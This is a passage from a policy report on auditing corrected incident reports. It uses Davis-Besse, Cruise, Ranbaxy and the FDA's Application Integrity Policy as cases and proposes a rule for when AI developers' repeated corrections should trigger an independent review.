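The drafts of that letter show that people disagreed about the limits. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer who had cleaned the head in 2000, first wrote that staff had inspected 95% of the nozzles that year. Prasoon Goyal, who had done the 1996 inspection and written the report on it, questioned the figure because so much boric acid was visible. Siemaszko changed it to a "majority", and then to 90% when a contractor asked what "majority" meant. Goyal objected again but signed the cover sheet. He later testified that he was uncomfortable signing it because the letter overstated the inspections.

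A government expert later watched the inspection videos and counted the nozzles for himself.

| Inspection | Nozzles FirstEnergy said staff had viewed, out of 69 | Nozzles the expert could see | Nozzles visible enough for the examination the NRC wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

FirstEnergy had said only that staff "viewed" the nozzles, so the expert's count of visible nozzles is the fairer comparison. For 1998, the company's figure and the expert's are close enough that an honest observer might have reported either, but the difference in 2000 is much harder to explain that way.

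### A correction that moved the claim to older evidence

FirstEnergy made one correction during the series, and it should have made a reader more suspicious. On 3 October David Geisen, an engineering manager, told the NRC on a conference call that staff had inspected 100% of the head. On 11 October the company showed the NRC a slide, based on information Geisen had compiled, stating that videos from 1998 or 2000 had cleared every nozzle. Geisen then realised that those two inspections had not covered the whole head. In its letter of 17 October the company based its claim of a complete inspection on the 1996 inspection instead.

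A claim register would show almost the same conclusion in each version, but with later versions citing evidence several years older. Siemaszko, who filled in the table of nozzles for that letter, had not seen the head in 1996 and relied on what others told him. An auditor who noticed the change in evidence should have asked for the original 1996 report, where Goyal had recorded that staff couldn't see much of the head.

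FirstEnergy's safety case depended on the new date. Its analysts assumed that no nozzle had begun to leak by May 1996 and that a crack would take seven and a half years to grow beyond a safe size, which gave the plant until late 2003. They needed a complete inspection in 1996 to justify starting the calculation then.

NRC staff remained unconvinced through October and most of November. On 28 November FirstEnergy offered to shut down the reactor on 16 February 2002, some weeks earlier than planned, and the NRC agreed on 4 December. Its approval cited all the letters but described the commitments in a further letter of 30 November as integral to the decision. The NRC had therefore relied only in part on the false statements.

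In 2005 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote that if it had known the reactor was leaking, it would have acted immediately to shut the plant down. This slightly overstates the effect of the letters. Nobody had confirmed a leak, so truthful answers would have revealed only that the inspections were poor. Those answers would probably still have led the NRC to insist on an inspection by December.

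In March 2002, during the shutdown, workers found a football-sized cavity in the head by chance, when a cracked nozzle moved. Boric acid had eaten through the 6.5-inch-thick carbon steel and left only a stainless-steel lining less than 0.4 inches thick.

An auditor who knows about the cavity may treat every earlier warning as obvious in hindsight. FirstEnergy's false statements were about how well staff had inspected and cleaned the head, and the company had records of that work. The authorities therefore did not have to prove that anyone at the company knew the cavity was there. Some staff were also taking the remaining deposits into account in their plans. A member of the 2000 cleaning crew testified that these deposits greatly concerned the people preparing for the 2002 shutdown.

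### The fine and the admission

In April 2005 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a fine of $5,450,000, the largest it had ever proposed, according to its *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005). FirstEnergy paid it that September. Of the total, $5 million was for running the reactor with a leak. Only $120,000, the legal maximum for a single violation on a single day, was for the false answers to the bulletin. Another $110,000 was for false internal records about the cleaning in 2000, and the remaining $220,000 was for two failures to deal with the deposits before restarting the plant.

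The NRC judged the false answers and the cleaning records to be wilful breaches of its accuracy rule. The same notice listed two other breaches of the rule that were not wilful, and the NRC imposed no fine for them. An auditor should likewise be prepared to reach different findings about different statements from the same company.

In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million, including $4.35 million for community projects, and prosecutors agreed to defer charges. The company admitted that the government could prove its employees "knowingly made false representations" to the NRC between 3 September and 28 November 2001. The admitted facts name none of the employees, but they repeatedly describe someone who had information contradicting a letter and also reviewed and approved it. That is much stronger evidence of knowledge than a contradictory report in the company's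 files.

### What one engineer knew

Establishing what individuals knew was harder. EHS Today's *Former FirstEnergy Employees Banished from Nuclear Industry* (2006) reported that the NRC barred four former FirstEnergy employees from the nuclear industry in January 2006. A grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Rodney Cook, the contractor who had coordinated the company's answers. Goyal and three other employees signed deferred prosecution agreements. Geisen's case was the only one that had opposite results in two forums.

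Geisen admitted at trial that the statements were false but denied knowing this at the time. He had not carried out the inspections, and he said he had trusted Siemaszko and others who knew more. Some of his conduct fits this account. When he could not explain the inspection videos to NRC staff on 8 November, he arranged for Siemaszko to go through them. But an NRC official recalled Geisen also telling staff at that meeting that he wouldn't bother to show the 2000 video because it was "even worse" than the one they were watching.

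The evidence against him came from several dates:

- In 2000 he lifted a hold that Siemaszko had placed on the reactor, on the basis that staff would clean off all the deposits. They did not.
- In June 2001 he approved a memo acknowledging that boric acid had hindered detailed inspection the year before.
- An investigator's handwritten notes recorded him saying that he had watched the inspection videos in August 2001. At trial he denied having reviewed them before he wrote the photograph captions.
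- Some time after 11 October he read a consultant's description of deposits "of considerable depth".

The consultant's description can't show what Geisen knew when he initialled the letter of 4 September. It is relevant to the two letters of 30 October if he had read it by then, but his statement to investigators doesn't establish whether he had. The strongest evidence concerned the second October letter, because Geisen wrote its captions himself. In one he stated that staff had "verified" that a pile of boric acid was not wet or active. He conceded that he had asked nobody about it while writing and was relying on an earlier conversation with Siemaszko, who had been recalling a conversation with someone else.

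The trial judge told the jury it could convict Geisen if he was aware of a high probability that the statements were false and deliberately avoided finding out, but not if he was only careless or foolish. In October 2007 the jury found Geisen guilty on three of five counts, which covered a general charge of concealment and the two letters of 30 October. It did not convict him over the letter of 17 October, which contained the same table of nozzles. The jury acquitted Cook. Geisen received three years' probation, a $7,500 fine and 200 hours of community service.

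The NRC's own tribunal reached a different result from the criminal court. In August 2009 a majority of an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board set aside the agency's order barring Geisen from nuclear work. In July 2010 the appeals court upheld his conviction, with one of its three judges dissenting in part. Six weeks later the NRC's commissioners upheld the Board's decision.

The outcomes probably differed because the two cases tested different things. The level of proof can't explain the difference, because a criminal trial demands more proof than an agency hearing. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of David Geisen* (2006), the agency's staff had barred him because they concluded that he had actual knowledge of the reactor's condition. The jury could also convict him for deliberately avoiding the truth. The appeals court asked whether any rational jury could have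 convicted, without reweighing the evidence, and the trial judge had already called it "a close case".

Geisen then sought more than $250,000 in legal fees from the government. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2011) denied the request, partly because the staff's case against him had been "substantially justified". The Board thus accepted that reasonable people could read the same emails and videos as proof that he knew.

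An auditor who finds that a person knew something should therefore state which definition of knowledge the finding meets. "Geisen knew" and "Geisen had strong reasons to suspect and did not check" are different findings, and the evidence for the second is stronger. A regulator can often act without choosing between them. The accuracy rule applied to FirstEnergy regardless of what Geisen knew, and the company paid its fine before his trial began.

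### The second account, written for an insurer

After the cavity was discovered, FirstEnergy told the NRC that a nozzle had leaked for more than four years because staff had not properly carried out the plant's corrosion programme. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in March 2004 after reviewing that explanation and the company's reforms. In December 2006 FirstEnergy gave its insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a different account.

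FirstEnergy was claiming $200 million on its insurance policy, the Toledo Blade (2007) reported. The policy covered only "a sudden and fortuitous event" that nobody could have foreseen, so corrosion that staff had missed for years was a poor basis for a claim. The company submitted expert testimony from two consultancies, Exponent and Altran, which concluded that the cavity might have formed as little as four months after substantial leakage began.

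The two periods measure slightly different things, since a nozzle could seep for years and then leak heavily for four months. But the accounts still conflicted on when staff could first have detected a leak, and how much blame the company deserved depended largely on that date.

FENOC's *Response to Demand for Information* (2007) describes who saw the testimony and when. On 5 December 2006 a small group that included senior managers received the draft. Some noticed that the timeline was much shorter than the one the NRC had accepted, and executives asked whether this affected safety. Exponent answered that the inspections now required would catch such cracks in time. FirstEnergy accepted this answer and sent the final version to the insurer on 18 December, but not to the NRC.

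On 23 February 2007 the insurer wrote that the industry's inspection rules might be inadequate if a cavity could grow within a single operating cycle. FirstEnergy told the NRC about the letter that day and sent the consultants' report on 20 March. The disclosure was prompt if the auditor counts from the insurer's letter, but eleven weeks late if the count starts when managers saw the discrepancy.

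The NRC asked for written answers, and on 2 May FirstEnergy replied that the consultants had described the timing more accurately, though it admitted that it had not evaluated all of their assumptions. In that letter the company adopted the consultants' shorter timeline, which it could until then have described as only an expert's opinion offered in a private dispute.

On 14 May the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with a *Demand for Information* (2007), which gave the company 30 days to answer under oath. The company had to explain how it had reviewed the testimony, how the new account differed from the old one, and whether it endorsed a second expert's report written for the same dispute. The NRC would then decide whether to take action over the company's licences.

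FirstEnergy answered on 13 June that it stood by its original explanation and accepted full responsibility. It also corrected its stated position in what it called a "clarification", saying that its May letter had been too narrow and might have wrongly suggested that it endorsed everything in the consultants' report. FirstEnergy conceded that it should have told the NRC in December 2006 or earlier, but maintained that no rule had required it to.

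That argument is stronger than it sounds, because a company must volunteer information only if it has identified a significant implication for public safety, and FirstEnergy had decided there was none. The NRC agreed in May 2007 that existing inspections were adequate even if the consultants were right. But the agency clearly had reason to check for itself whether the explanation behind the restart was still valid.

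The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its *Confirmatory Order* (2007) on 15 August with FirstEnergy's consent and imposed no fine. The company had to screen technical reports written for commercial disputes for anything the NRC might need to know. It also had to train selected employees, including some outside the nuclear subsidiary, to recognise such information, and hire an outside consultant to check a few months later whether the training had worked.

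Insurance claims, court filings and statements to investors belong in the auditor's record of an incident. They can reveal more than a regulatory filing because the company has a different motive when it writes them. FirstEnergy gained with the NRC by accepting blame and showing that it had fixed the cause, but it gained with its insurer by showing that nobody could have foreseen the damage. The auditor can't assume that either account is honest, but can check which facts appear in both.

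Such documents are often private, and the NRC learned of this one only because the insurer complained. An auditor can ask the developer to list every proceeding in which it has given an account of the incident, and to disclose new ones. FirstEnergy's agreement with prosecutors came close to this by barring the company, until the end of 2006, from contradicting the admitted facts, even in litigation. Those facts covered the inspections and the letters but not how fast the leak had grown, so the testimony sent on 18 December probably did not breach the agreement. A regulator could draft a similar clause that also covers the cause and timing of an incident.

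### Whether an omitted assessment was a false answer

A dispute inside the NRC shows how easily an auditor can mishandle this kind of evidence. In April 2007, the agency asked FirstEnergy for any assessments of the Exponent report that the company had received from others. FirstEnergy already had a draft from a consultant, Hub Miller, who thought it "a close call" whether the company should update its formal incident report. FirstEnergy did not mention the draft in its 2 May answer but quoted from it in June. An NRC employee argued that the May answer was incomplete and broke the accuracy rule.

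In *Differing Professional Opinion Panel Report*, Boland, Reynolds and Starkey (2009) found no violation. NRC staff told them that the question was meant to obtain technical assessments, but Miller had written about reporting duties and the restart decision. His assessment was also still a draft and would not have changed any decision.

The reasoning about materiality is sound, but the reasoning about the question is weaker. FirstEnergy had only the question's wording to go on, and that wording did not limit the question to technical assessments. A regulator that later reads its own question narrowly excuses an omission that the company may have made for another reason. An auditor should judge the answer against the question as written and decide separately whether the omission mattered.

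Boland and colleagues also found that the officials who first rejected the employee's complaint had not read Miller's assessment. They had relied on an inspector's summary, and their minutes wrongly recorded that the inspector had judged Miller's document not to be an assessment of the Exponent report. Anyone reading the minutes later would have thought that the person who read the document had made the decision.

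### Cruise's reports of a pedestrian collision

At Davis-Besse, the crucial facts were in reports up to five years old. In the Cruise collision of 2 October 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Cruise staff learned within hours that the car had dragged her.

The boards of Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. In January 2024 the firm reported that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders and lawyers, had known about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Cruise's representatives did not mention it in those meetings. The firm found that they had intended to show the dragging by playing the full video, without describing it, but that a poor internet connection had probably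 kept some officials from seeing the video properly.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said instead that Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. An auditor could check both accounts against the file Cruise played, the record of the video call and notes from both sides. Even by Cruise's account, its staff knew the connection was poor, and they could have described the dragging in one sentence.

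The written reports are harder to excuse, because an internet fault can't explain why they omitted a fact. Cruise left the dragging out of both the crash report that NHTSA requires within a day and the follow-up ten days after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting the media's false impression that their car had caused the accident. They moved quickly to correct that impression but did not correct an error that helped the company.

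The law firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. The authorities were less forgiving:

- California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023.
- The California Public Utilities Commission approved a penalty of $112,500 in June 2024.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, along with at least two years of closer oversight.
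- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and the prosecutors deferred charges.

The firm's finding is hard to reconcile fully with the criminal admission. This may be partly because the finding relied on what leaders intended in the meetings, while the criminal case concerned a written report. Cruise's own boards had also commissioned the firm's work. An auditor should use such an investigation for the facts it gathered, such as who knew and by what hour, but judge intent independently.

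### Facts in logs that nobody has read

AI developers hold many records that no nuclear plant had in 2001. A model's transcripts may contain clear evidence of an incident that no employee has seen. For example, Anthropic's July count omitted the January 2026 incident, although the company already had the transcript when it published the count.

A developer can have a transcript without knowing what is in it, so the auditor has to ask how easily someone could have found the fact. Scanning for signs of internet access, as Anthropic did in its second search, is a fairly obvious check. Omitting it in July suggests some carelessness, though the company was working quickly and had a great many transcripts. The case would look worse if an automated monitor had flagged the January transcript and an employee had closed the alert. The auditor should ask for the alerts and find out what staff did with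 them and how many others they received that week. When an employee has seen the problem, as happened at OpenAI in May 2026, the auditor can go straight to asking whom that person told.

A regulator needs surviving records to establish what a developer knew at each filing. The NRC could prove what FirstEnergy knew partly because its rules required the plant to keep inspection records from 1996 onwards. The state laws on frontier developers require companies to keep the unredacted text of what they publish, but they don't cover drafts, chat messages or monitoring alerts, which a company may delete on a routine schedule. A regulator should ask the developer to preserve these records as soon as the first incident report arrives, before anyone knows whether a correction will follow.

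## When revisions should trigger an independent review

A regulator can learn a lot from a developer's documents, including who knew what on each date. But the developer also holds the logs and test data that would show whether the latest version of its disclosure or report is right, so the regulator may eventually have to send in reviewers the developer doesn't control. Such a review is slow and expensive, and most corrections don't justify one.

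The American state laws on frontier developers don't specify when a series of corrections should lead to a review. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, but the AI Act doesn't tie that power to corrections. Since 1991, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a written test for applications to sell drugs and medical devices.

### The FDA's Application Integrity Policy

Investigations that began in 1988 found that four FDA employees had taken illegal payments from generic drug makers and that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications. The FDA responded with *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), now called the Application Integrity Policy.

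FDA invokes its Application Integrity Policy when a "pattern or practice" of wrongful conduct raises a significant question about the reliability of the data in an application. The agency's 1998 staff procedures, also titled *Application Integrity Policy*, define a pattern as more than one error or act on a subject that matters to the application, so two can be enough. A practice can be a single act or process. An official must also decide, in writing, that any untrue statement was material.

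The FDA doesn't have to show that anyone lied, and errors caused by negligence or incompetence also count. Some commenters on the draft wanted the agency to prove intent first, but it refused because carelessness can also make data unreliable.

If the doubt concerns only one application, staff normally deal with it in the ordinary review, for example by rejecting that application. They invoke the policy for a single application only when ordinary review can't deal with the problem, as when the company has no working system for checking its data. Once they invoke it, the process runs roughly as follows:

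1. The FDA names the affected applications and stops spending scientific reviewers' time on them. It asks the company to reply within ten days with its plans for each one.
2. The FDA begins a "validity assessment", in which it works out how far the misconduct reached, inspects the company and examines the company's own audit.
3. The company brings in a qualified outside consultant to look for every instance of wrongdoing. The FDA receives the consultant's reports at the same time as the company.
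4. The company removes anyone who may have been involved from authority over FDA matters.
5. The company withdraws doubtful applications. If it wants to replace false data, it normally has to file a new application that identifies the false parts, with a certificate of accuracy from its most senior responsible official.
6. The company carries out a written plan to prevent a recurrence, and the FDA inspects again before it resumes review.

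A consultant's audit only supplements the FDA's own investigation. When one commenter cited a consultant who had failed to uncover false statements, the agency replied that it would not accept a consultant's findings without investigating further.

The FDA also refused to limit the policy to applications in which it had already found false data. Every company that had bribed an FDA employee had also submitted fraudulent data, and investigators who found problems in one application usually found them in others. These companies were already under suspicion, so the pattern may be weaker among other companies.

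### Ranbaxy's conflicting corrections

To set a drug's expiry date, a manufacturer stores samples at a specified temperature and tests them at intervals, such as after three, six and nine months. In February 2006, FDA inspectors at the Paonta Sahib plant of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, found hundreds of samples in refrigerators that the company had not mentioned in its applications. Samples usually keep better in the cold, so the results could have made the drugs look more stable than they were.

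Ranbaxy then corrected its data several times. In its letter to the company, the FDA (2009) described what was wrong with the corrections.

| Date | What Ranbaxy submitted | What the FDA found |
|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | Corrected test dates for several drugs | Staff had done some tests months later than reported, and had done tests supposedly months apart within days of each other |
| After August 2006 | Annual reports on two of the same drugs | The reports contained the false dates again |
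| 18 June 2007 | Corrected data for a pending drug, with an assurance that no earlier conclusion about its stability had changed | An impurity that Ranbaxy had reported as within limits was above them in one batch |
| 27 July 2007 | Results of an audit of its data | Pending applications contained 2,257 wrong dates and 1,385 wrong test results; 15 approved ones contained 1,676 errors |
| 1 November 2007 | Corrected reports on simvastatin, a cholesterol drug | The reports omitted refrigeration that the July version had disclosed for the same batches, and some dates and results differed |

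On the same day in June, Ranbaxy gave the FDA a broader assurance, writing that "in no case" had the corrections affected its conclusions about a sample's stability. According to *Ranbaxy Laboratories, Ltd. et al. v. Burwell et al*, a ruling by a federal court in Washington, the company was two days from losing its chance to be the only seller of a generic version of another drug for 180 days. It wanted the FDA to lift a hold on the plant's applications before then.

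In July the company's lawyer described the errors as a tiny proportion of the data. That could be true even with thousands of errors, so neither the total nor the rate is enough to judge how serious they were. The two versions for simvastatin are better evidence of a problem, because three employees had prepared, checked and approved each version, and at least one version had to be wrong.

On 25 February 2009 the FDA invoked the policy for all applications containing data from the plant. *Ranbaxy's Manufacturing Woes Deepen; FDA Invokes AIP Against Paonta Sahib Facility* (Karst, 2009) called this an unusual step. Fortune's *Dirty Medicine* (2013) explained that the burden of proof had moved to the company. Ranbaxy's shares fell 18%, and its chief executive stepped down within three months.

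In January 2012 Ranbaxy agreed to a court order whose terms included an audit of pending applications and the withdrawal of any with untrue statements of material fact (Skadden, 2013). The order also set penalties for future violations. RAPS's *DOJ Files Groundbreaking Consent Decree* reported a maximum of $30 million a year for untrue statements to the FDA, three times the maximum for distributing drugs from the Indian factories with quality problems.

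Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges in May 2013, and the company agreed to pay $500 million, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). GaBI Online's *Ranbaxy pays US$500 million to resolve US litigation* noted that the company admitted giving false test dates in annual reports filed in 2006 and 2007.

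### Whether the FDA acted too slowly

Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy employee who had investigated the company's data while working there, wrote to the FDA in August 2005. The agency invoked the policy three and a half years later. Fortune reported that Ranbaxy received six new approvals in the first nine months after Thakur's warning. In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of 30 Ranbaxy products, including 11 it had approved since the warning.

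The policy requires only a pattern of errors on important matters, and the FDA had one by August 2006, when Ranbaxy corrected the dates for several drugs. The need to prove fraud therefore can't explain why the FDA took another 30 months to take the formal step in 2009. The FDA did need time to check Thakur's claims, and the formal step changed less than it seems, because by June 2006 the agency was already recommending against approval of new applications from the plant.

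The earlier hold also failed to stop five of Ranbaxy's applications from plants with serious quality problems, which the FDA tentatively approved while its investigation was under way. Tentative approval means that a drug qualifies for approval but a patent or similar right still blocks its sale. FDA Law Blog's *Enough is Enough* (2014) describes a petition asking the agency to approve rival drugs that Ranbaxy's claims to exclusivity were holding back. The FDA withdrew two of the tentative approvals in November 2014, calling them mistakes. A court upheld the withdrawals but wrote that the agency's practices "raise grave concerns".

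Ranbaxy also got around the policy. It had applied to make generic Lipitor at one of its Indian plants, then moved the planned production to a factory in the United States, and the FDA approved the drug in November 2011. The agency said it had to judge applications facility by facility. Judging each facility separately is reasonable when the problem is in a laboratory, but it doesn't address problems with the company's management.

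The FDA rarely uses its Application Integrity Policy. Its *Application Integrity Policy List* names 11 firms, five of them out of business. The agency has added only two firms since the start of 2009: Ranbaxy, whose Paonta Sahib plant is still listed, and a Florida company added in 2011 and removed ten years later. Gibbs (2005) called the policy powerful but relatively unknown.

Falsified data is still a problem. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported in 2026 that the agency was warning about outside laboratories that falsify test data. The list is therefore probably short because the FDA prefers milder tools, not because few companies submit false data. The agency now wants to extend its review deadlines when it discovers data problems in generic drug applications, according to Pink Sheet's *GDUFA IV*. It also uses warning letters and import bans, many of which appear in FDA's *Regulatory Actions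 Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*. Officials will hesitate to invoke a policy that stops all of a plant's applications, so an AI regulator should have a milder option as well.

### Separating errors from deceit

*The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research* (Hennes, Leone and Miller, 2008) sorts a large number of companies' financial restatements into errors and "irregularities", meaning intentional misreporting. It classifies a restatement as an irregularity if the company described it with a word such as "fraud" or "irregularity", if the SEC or the Justice Department investigated it, or if someone else investigated it independently. It treats the rest as errors.

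Hennes and colleagues found that share prices fell 14% when companies corrected irregularities and 2% when they corrected errors. Lawsuits alleging fraud followed most of the irregularities but only one of the errors. Investors evidently cared much more about the kind of correction than about the fact that a company had made one.

A regulator can't use this method unchanged to decide whether to start an investigation, because two of the three signs are themselves investigations. The method works in hindsight, after someone else has already decided to investigate.

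Some revisions that look deceitful may also be the result of poor bookkeeping. *Accounting Restatements* used late filing of annual reports, and spelling mistakes in them, as signs that a company had spent too little on its accounting systems. Companies that had spent more were less likely to restate their accounts the following year. Once the researchers allowed for this spending, the usual measures of a motive to misreport explained less, especially for restatements that others had flagged as fraud. Whether the cause is deceit or poor bookkeeping matters less for deciding on an independent review than for deciding on a penalty, because a developer that can't keep track of its own test results needs outside checking even if everyone there is honest.

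Investors seem to remember a serious correction for a long time. CPA Practice Advisor (2014) described a study in which investors responded less to a company's earnings reports for 11 quarters after a material restatement.

*Can Management Turnover Restore the Financial Statement Credibility of Restating Firms* (2014) examined whether companies that replaced their managers after a restatement were less likely to restate again. It cites earlier research suggesting that new managers may not improve internal controls unless they are significantly better qualified. A developer that dismisses its head of testing after a bad correction therefore hasn't shown that its next report will be right. The FDA's policy asks companies both to remove the people involved and to have an outside audit.

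### Why counting corrections is not enough

American companies restated their accounts 330 times in 2002 and 1,420 times in 2006, according to the magazine CFO. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002, and experts told the magazine that many of the later restatements corrected inadvertent errors. Companies may just have been checking their accounts more carefully, but a regulator that only counted restatements would have concluded that the accounts were getting much worse.

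The direction of the corrections seems more informative. Suppose a developer corrects five claims about an incident, and every correction makes the incident look worse. If honest errors were equally likely in both directions, the chance of this would be (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32. One possible explanation is that the developer had been playing the incident down.

Honest corrections to incident reports tend to make the incident look worse, because investigators report what they have found and then find more. The number of affected systems usually grows, for example, and all three changes to the Fukushima severity rating were upwards. If 80% of honest corrections make an incident look worse, five in a row would do so about 1 time in 3, even if every correction were honest.

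To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one developer in ten is concealing something, and that 95% of such a developer's corrections make the incident look worse. The table applies Bayes' rule, which combines the starting odds with how likely the evidence is under each explanation.

| Share of honest corrections that make an incident look worse | Chance of five out of five from an honest developer | Chance that a developer with five out of five is concealing something |
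|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 73% |
| 80% | 33% | 21% |

The same five corrections suggest probable concealment in the first row and probable honesty in the second. A regulator that doesn't know the true share can't tell which row applies.

The calculation also treats each correction as independent, although one mistake can change several claims. For example, when Anthropic discovered that it had missed some transcripts, it had to change both the number of incidents and the earliest date. A regulator that watches many developers will also see some striking runs by chance. Even if the odds are equal, there is a 47% chance that at least one of 20 honest developers will have five out of five.

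### A proposed rule

The rule below draws on the cases from drug approval, nuclear licensing, vehicle safety and accounting, but no regulator has adopted it. It applies only to material claims. The auditor counts each cause of revision once, however many rows it changes in the register. Filling a gap that the developer openly marked at the time doesn't count.

| Event | Number that should trigger a review | Reason |
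|---|---|---|
| The developer reverses an unqualified assurance that a risk was low or a safeguard worked | One | People may have relied on the assurance when they decided to use the model |
| Someone altered, backdated or invented test results or logs | One | Every claim based on those records is now in doubt |
| A search behind a claim of completeness turns out to have missed things | One | Nobody knows what else the search missed |
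| An outsider finds an error that the developer then corrects | Two in 12 months | A second case suggests that the developer's own checks don't work |
| The developer changes the same claim again | Two changes, or three if it found every error itself | The replacement was wrong too |
| The developer misses a deadline for a report or promised update without warning the regulator | Two on one incident | One delay may be down to workload |

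Regulators have acted on a single event before. The NRC ordered an outside review at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in 1981 after its owner found that engineers had used the wrong drawings. Japan's regulator suspended its examination of the Tsuruga reactor over rewritten borehole data. The threshold of two follows the FDA's definition of a pattern. The 12-month window is a judgement, and a regulator could reasonably choose another period.

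The developer should have a short time, perhaps ten working days, to show that a review is unnecessary. It would have to hand over the underlying evidence and let the regulator's staff try to reproduce its new conclusion. If they can reproduce it, a longer review would add little.

The review should cover every claim that relied on the same evidence, tool or team. If an automated search failed, the reviewers should check its other uses, including on other models. Otherwise a developer could carry on elsewhere, as Ranbaxy did when it moved production of its generic Lipitor to another plant.

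For a material change below the threshold, the regulator should ask the developer to explain it in writing, following the columns of the claim register. Staff can then check a sample of the evidence. Immaterial changes only need an entry in the register. The FDA made an immaterial change five days after its letter to Ranbaxy, when it clarified that the company's lawyer had passed on the audit results but had not produced them.

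The regulator should also be free to order a review below the threshold if it gives written reasons. Otherwise, a developer with one error found by an outsider, one missed deadline and one rewritten claim would avoid review.

### Testing the rule

The table compares the proposed rule with a simple counting rule, under which the regulator orders a review after three corrections that make matters look worse.

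| Record | Review under the simple count? | Review under the proposed rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima severity ratings, 2011 | Yes | No, because the ratings were openly provisional |
| FirstEnergy's letters about Davis-Besse, 2001 | No, it made only one correction | Yes, once the company dropped the inspections behind its claim that staff had examined the whole reactor head |
| Ranbaxy's test data, 2006–2007 | Unclear, since a wrong date has no obvious direction | Yes, in August 2006, over the false test dates |
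| Anthropic's security incidents, 2026 | Yes | Yes, because the first search missed transcripts |
| OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | No | Probably not, since most of the figures measured performance; OpenAI would have to explain the edits |

The proposed rule does better on Fukushima and Davis-Besse, but these cases helped shape it, so they are a weak test. Before adopting the rule, a regulator should try it on registers from other incidents and record how often a review would have found something new.

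Anthropic's case looks most like a false alarm, because the company found and disclosed the omission itself. But its first search had also seemed adequate when it published the July figures, so an outsider has good reason to check the second. If METR's investigation was independent enough, a regulator could accept it as the review, which would create little extra work for Anthropic.

A developer that never corrects anything is harder to catch with a rule based on corrections. Such a rule would not have triggered a review of TEPCO's use of "core damage". At Ranbaxy, the first warning came from an insider, Thakur. Fortune reported that he initially wrote to several regulators under a pseudonym and got no reply. Regulators therefore need a separate way to act on credible reports from employees, whether or not the company has changed its account.

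Reviews also take time from engineers who may still be dealing with the incident, and there may be few qualified reviewers. When the FDA orders a review, it also halts the company's pending applications, but it limits the harm by letting important new treatments continue. An AI regulator can limit the harm further by ordering a review without halting a developer's pending applications or releases, which would cause less disruption than the FDA caused at Paonta Sahib.

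The most serious objection, as with the NRC's penalties, is that developers will stop making corrections. When the FDA proposed its policy, one commenter warned that a company that discovered fraud, and thought the agency unlikely to find it, would have no reason to report it. The FDA agreed that incentives mattered but said they belonged in its policy on penalties, which left the problem unsolved.

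The people who sign corrections may also fear for their jobs. *Restatements and their ripple effects insights* (Pupecki, 2024) reports that in 2023, 30% of companies that restated their accounts changed their finance chief, compared with 19% of other companies. The figures don't show that the restatements caused the departures, and some of those finance chiefs may have deserved to go, but an employee who has just found an error may still be worried.

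The proposed rule partly reduces this risk. Errors that a developer finds itself don't count towards the two corrections found by outsiders, and the developer gets an extra chance before repeated changes to one claim lead to a review. If the developer promptly reports a failed search, the regulator can start from the developer's own repeat search and keep the review narrow. If the developer hides the failure and someone else finds it, the regulator should order a broader review and consider a separate penalty for hiding it. None of this will persuade a developer that is confident nobody will find out. Preserving logs and protecting employees who speak up are more likely to work, because they make discovery more likely.

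Developers could also avoid the rule by never claiming that a search was complete. As soon as the first incident report arrives, a regulator can prevent this by asking how the developer searched, what it left out and why. The answer gives the auditor a dated claim to test, even if the public statement is vague.

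## Setting up an independent review that the developer does not control

A regulator that orders an independent review must decide who carries it out, what evidence the reviewers can see and who reads their conclusions first. In 1981 the NRC did not settle some of these questions when it ordered a review of Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast, and by the end of the year it was investigating the review.

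### The wrong diagram at Diablo Canyon

On 22 September 1981 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) received a licence to load fuel into Unit 1 and test it at up to 5% of full power. Within days, while answering an NRC question, the company discovered that its engineers had used a diagram of the wrong unit to work out how an earthquake would shake pipes and equipment in part of the containment building. PG&E reported the error, promised not to load fuel, and found more errors when it checked related work.

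NRC inspectors then visited PG&E and URS/Blume, a contractor that had done seismic analysis for the plant. They found that PG&E had not required such contractors to follow federal quality-assurance rules until late 1977 or early 1978, and had handled much of the URS/Blume work informally. The wrong diagram was therefore unlikely to be an isolated mistake. If nobody controlled which drawings went to the contractor, other calculations could have the same fault.

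The commissioners suspended the licence on 19 November. In NRC's *Order Suspending License* (1981) they wrote that they would not have allowed it if they had known about the errors in September. Before PG&E could load fuel, it had to complete an "independent design verification program" covering the seismic work of its contractors before June 1978. The reviewers had to:

1. compare the quality procedures of PG&E and each contractor with the federal rules;
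2. map the design chain, showing every point at which one group passed information to another;
3. check whether people had followed the procedures at those points;
4. test a sample of calculations, concentrating on the weak points they had found;
5. enlarge the sample if it revealed problems, using criteria set in advance.

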